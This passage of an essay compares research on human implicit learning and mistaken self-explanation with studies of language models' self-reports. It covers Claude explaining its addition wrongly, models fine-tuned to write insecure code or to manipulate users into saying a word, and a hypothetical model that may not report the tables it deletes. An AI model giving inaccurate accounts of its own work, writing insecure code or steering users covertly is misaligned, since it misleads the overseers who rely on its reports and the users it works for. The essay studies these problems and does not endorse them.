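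The obvious strategy of always employing 900 workers fails. If the output is 6,000 tons, then without the random changes it jumps to 12,000, falls back to 6,000, and keeps alternating. The player should first employ 700 or 800 workers, which gives 8,000 or 10,000 tons. The experimenters count both as on target.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control systems of this kind and then fill in a questionnaire about them. Practice improved only people's control, and instruction about how the system worked improved only their answers, which is a double dissociation in healthy people.

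The separation was not complete, however. People who received the instruction and had to talk aloud while they worked got better at control, but talking aloud had no effect without the instruction. They could apparently use the rule if something made them keep it in mind, much as learners in Anderson's first stage repeat their instructions.

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer questions about it worse, as if one kind of learning interfered with the other. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. In a typical question, people have to predict what will happen if the output is 6,000 tons and the player employs 900 workers, which is one of 144 possible combinations. Good players stay close to the target, so they see fewer of these combinations,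 and therefore fewer of the answers, than bad players, whose output varies more.

Their two experiments supported this explanation, though only under some conditions. People who controlled the factory better saw fewer combinations, and people who saw more combinations answered more questions correctly. In the first experiment, people answered an average of about 5 of the 12 questions correctly. Guessing would have given them 3 at most, so they could state something about the system.

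### Whether the questions were good enough

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that nobody had satisfactorily shown that people learn without awareness. To show this, the questions used to test awareness would have to be about the knowledge people actually use and be sensitive enough to bring out everything they consciously know.

Some experiments from the 1950s failed the first condition. People said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. They began to say more plurals but couldn't state the rule. In 1961 Donelson Dulany showed that they were knowingly following a different rule, which was to keep naming the same kind of thing. Someone who had heard "umhmm" after "emeralds" might go on to "rubies", which is also a plural. The experimenters missed this because they were looking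 for an answer about plurals.

The same might be true of the sugar factory. A player might learn separate facts, such as that 800 workers is the right number when the output is 6,000 tons, and be aware of each one without being able to state the equation. This would fit Logan's theory, in which practice builds up a store of past answers.

On the second condition, Shanks and St. John pointed out that a questionnaire gives people fewer reminders than the task itself. They suggested asking each player to teach a partner. If the partner then does equally well, the player could put the knowledge into words. More sensitive tests have sometimes found knowledge that people seemed to lack. In *Conscious knowledge and changes in performance in sequence learning* (1992), Perruchet and Amorim had people respond to a repeating sequence of signals. Tests of recall and recognition showed that participants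 had reliable explicit knowledge of parts of the sequence.

In 1988 Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent seemed to have stronger evidence for two systems. People tried to make a simulated person friendly by choosing how to treat it. In one version of the task, its reply depended on their latest choice, and in the other, on the choice before that. When the rule changed, people who were also generating random letters or digits had more trouble with the first version, but people with no extra task had more trouble with the second. Green and Shanks could not reproduce this result in 1993.

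In *Implicit learning*, a later reply to critics, Shanks and St. John still found almost no evidence of learning outside awareness. But their objection does little to weaken the evidence from amnesia, because a skill can outlast any memory of practising it even if the learning was conscious. H.M. may have been well aware of what he was learning while he traced the star, and forgotten it by the next day.

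### Wrong explanations of one's own choices

People can also be wrong about why they have just done something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

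They also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

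Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices. They rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, and are right when the real cause is plausible. Outsiders therefore make the same mistakes. For example, people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants in experiments on this effect denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments also predicted no influence.

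Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't tell from their results how often people are wrong in daily life. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because many researchers cited it but no research programme continued its work.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

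A language model can also give a plausible but wrong account of its own work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. Some of its internal features estimated the answer at about 92. Others worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1.

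*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another unfamiliar method in three other models, which represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by something like turning the hand of a clock. We can illustrate this by finding the last digit of 6 + 9 on a clock face with the ten digits 36 degrees apart. 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

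Anthropic's researchers think Claude learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. It learned to explain by imitating human-written explanations of how people add, which were in its training data. Claude's account is therefore the one an outsider would give, as Nisbett and Wilson found with people's explanations of their own behavior.

A model may be able to use a method in many contexts even if it can't describe it. Claude's addition looks procedural, because it shows in performance and Claude can't describe it accurately. It isn't tied to familiar-looking sums, though we might expect that of a procedural skill. The features that add a final 6 and a final 9 were also active when the model read a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the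 prediction changed to 1998.

### Correct methods and wrong answers

Models can also resemble Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxims but plays badly. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and gave the difference as 0.21. When asked to explain how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly, used the same two numbers as an example and got the right answer. GPT-4o made the same mistake and could also explain the method.

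Zhang then gave three models 20 multiplication problems with 5-digit numbers and 20 with 10-digit numbers. The prompt set out the whole method. For 93810 × 24592, for instance, it split the second number into 2 + 90 + 500 + 4,000 + 20,000, listed the five multiplications and left a space for their sum.

| Model | Correct answers, 5 digits | Correct answers, 10 digits | Correct steps, 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
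| GPT-4o | 5% | 0% | 76–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 0% | 95–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 95–100% |

Gemini and Claude failed at the final addition when the numbers had 10 digits. Zhang believes that models store instructions separately from the ability to carry them out. Zhang expects larger models to have the same problem because the separation follows from how models are built.

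The multiplication test is weak evidence for this because the prompt stated the method, so the models didn't have to state it themselves. They failed at adding as many as ten very long numbers, which most people couldn't do in their heads either. Zhang also found that Llama 2 represented instructions for a sum differently from the completed sum, while its representations of completed sums in words and in symbols were more alike. But both kinds of completed sum contained the answer, which could explain the similarity.

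Zhang's argument about how models are built is mathematical. A feed-forward layer of the kind Zhang analyses computes a function made of flat pieces, while multiplication is curved everywhere:

∂²(xy)/∂x∂y = 1, but this quantity is 0 on any flat piece

So no such layer can exactly multiply arbitrarily large numbers. But a model can spread the work over many layers or written steps, and it only has to make the right digit the most likely output. Even GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model than those Zhang tested, learned to multiply long numbers without writing out the intermediate steps.

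Zhang's claim also leaves out models that use tools or long written reasoning. Models using long reasoning solved open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can do more than describe methods. The mistake about 9.11 is better read as evidence that a quick answer can be wrong even when the model can explain how to get it right.

### Describing a disposition learned from examples

Models are sometimes better at describing what they tend to do than how they do it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could describe behaviour that their training data only demonstrated. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used three of the same tasks with other models:

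- One model learned to take risks, for example by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The researchers then asked, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"
- Another learned to write insecure code, and had to rate how secure its code was from 0 to 100.
- Others learned a game in which they had to get someone to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves. The questions asked which word they wanted the user to say, or for a film with that word in its title.

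Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how small a change to the model was enough. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves a table of parameters W as it is and adds the product of two smaller tables:

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 1, B and A together contain only 8,000, and they can push the layer's output along only one line. The researchers also tried adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. They counted the share of answers that correctly described the behaviour:

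| Trained behaviour | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, best single layer | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Such a small change suggests a simple explanation for the first result. If the vector makes anything to do with risk more attractive, the model will choose the gamble and will also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be true, but it would come from the same attraction to risk rather than being a report on the model's other choices. This explanation works less well for the word game, because a model that names its word is doing the opposite of what it was trained to do.

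The ability was also specific to each domain. With the risk vectors, only 18–22% of answers in the test about code counted as correct descriptions, and with the code vectors, 10–11% of answers in the test about risk did. However, a vector that makes a model take risks would contain little information about the code the model writes, so the model might still have one general way of describing itself, which it had before the fine-tuning and which uses whatever the vector adds.

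These models learned from demonstrations but could still state what they had learned. In people, a disposition the learner can state would usually count as at least partly declarative. So we can't tell from the kind of training data whether a model will be able to describe what it has learned.

### Noticing a concept that researchers inserted

A model might correctly describe its tendencies without being able to detect anything about its current internal activity. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this kind of detection by inserting a concept into Claude's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how such detection works in models whose parameters are public.

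In the main experiment, the researchers added a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to a middle layer of Gemma 3 27B and then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so it isn't surprising if the model names bread. It is more interesting if the model answers yes with an added vector and no without one.

At a moderate strength, the model noticed 10.8% of the inserted concepts and never reported one that wasn't there. Suppose that the researchers insert a concept in half of the trials. A "yes" is then almost certainly right, but a "no" lowers the probability of an inserted concept only from 50% to

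0.892 / (0.892 + 1) = 47%.

Training a model to refuse requests seems to suppress these reports, perhaps because the model also learns to deny having thoughts. Removing a direction linked to refusal raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.3%. At those rates, if half the trials contained something to detect, a "yes" would be right about 90% of the time and a "no" would be wrong about 28% of the time.

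The ability comes from a particular kind of training. Before this training, Gemma said yes about 40% of the time, whether or not there was anything to detect. Fine-tuning another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, on demonstrations did not help. The model could tell whether there was anything to detect only after training on pairs of answers, which made the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

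The researchers also found that noticing and naming a concept rely on largely different parts of the model. Some features respond to the unusual activity and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model say no. Later layers identify the concept. A model can therefore notice a change without being able to say what changed.

### What the company can learn by asking

Suppose the company asks its three models whether they admit their mistakes, and all three say yes. The prompted model has the instruction in its prompt, so its answer is little evidence of what it will do after hours of other work. The document-trained model was trained on thousands of texts stating that it admits mistakes. It may be like the models trained on the shipping charter, which could still state the rules after they had mostly stopped following them.

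The demonstration-trained model was not trained on such descriptions, so its answer is somewhat better evidence that the chats changed its behaviour. But most assistants would probably answer yes to this question, so the company should also ask the same model before fine-tuning and compare the answers.

The company could also adapt Shanks and St. John's idea of teaching a partner. It would have the demonstration-trained model write instructions for dealing with mistakes, then give them to a copy of the model without the fine-tuning. If the copy reports deleted tables as often as the first model does, the first model can put what it learned into words. If the copy reports fewer, the instructions may leave something out, or the copy may be bad at following them.

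The company still has to run the overnight test, because a model's account of its habits may not match what it does. A model may report every deletion overnight and still give a wrong account of when it reports mistakes, just as Claude got the sum right and explained it wrongly. The wrong account matters if people use it to decide which of the model's reports to check.
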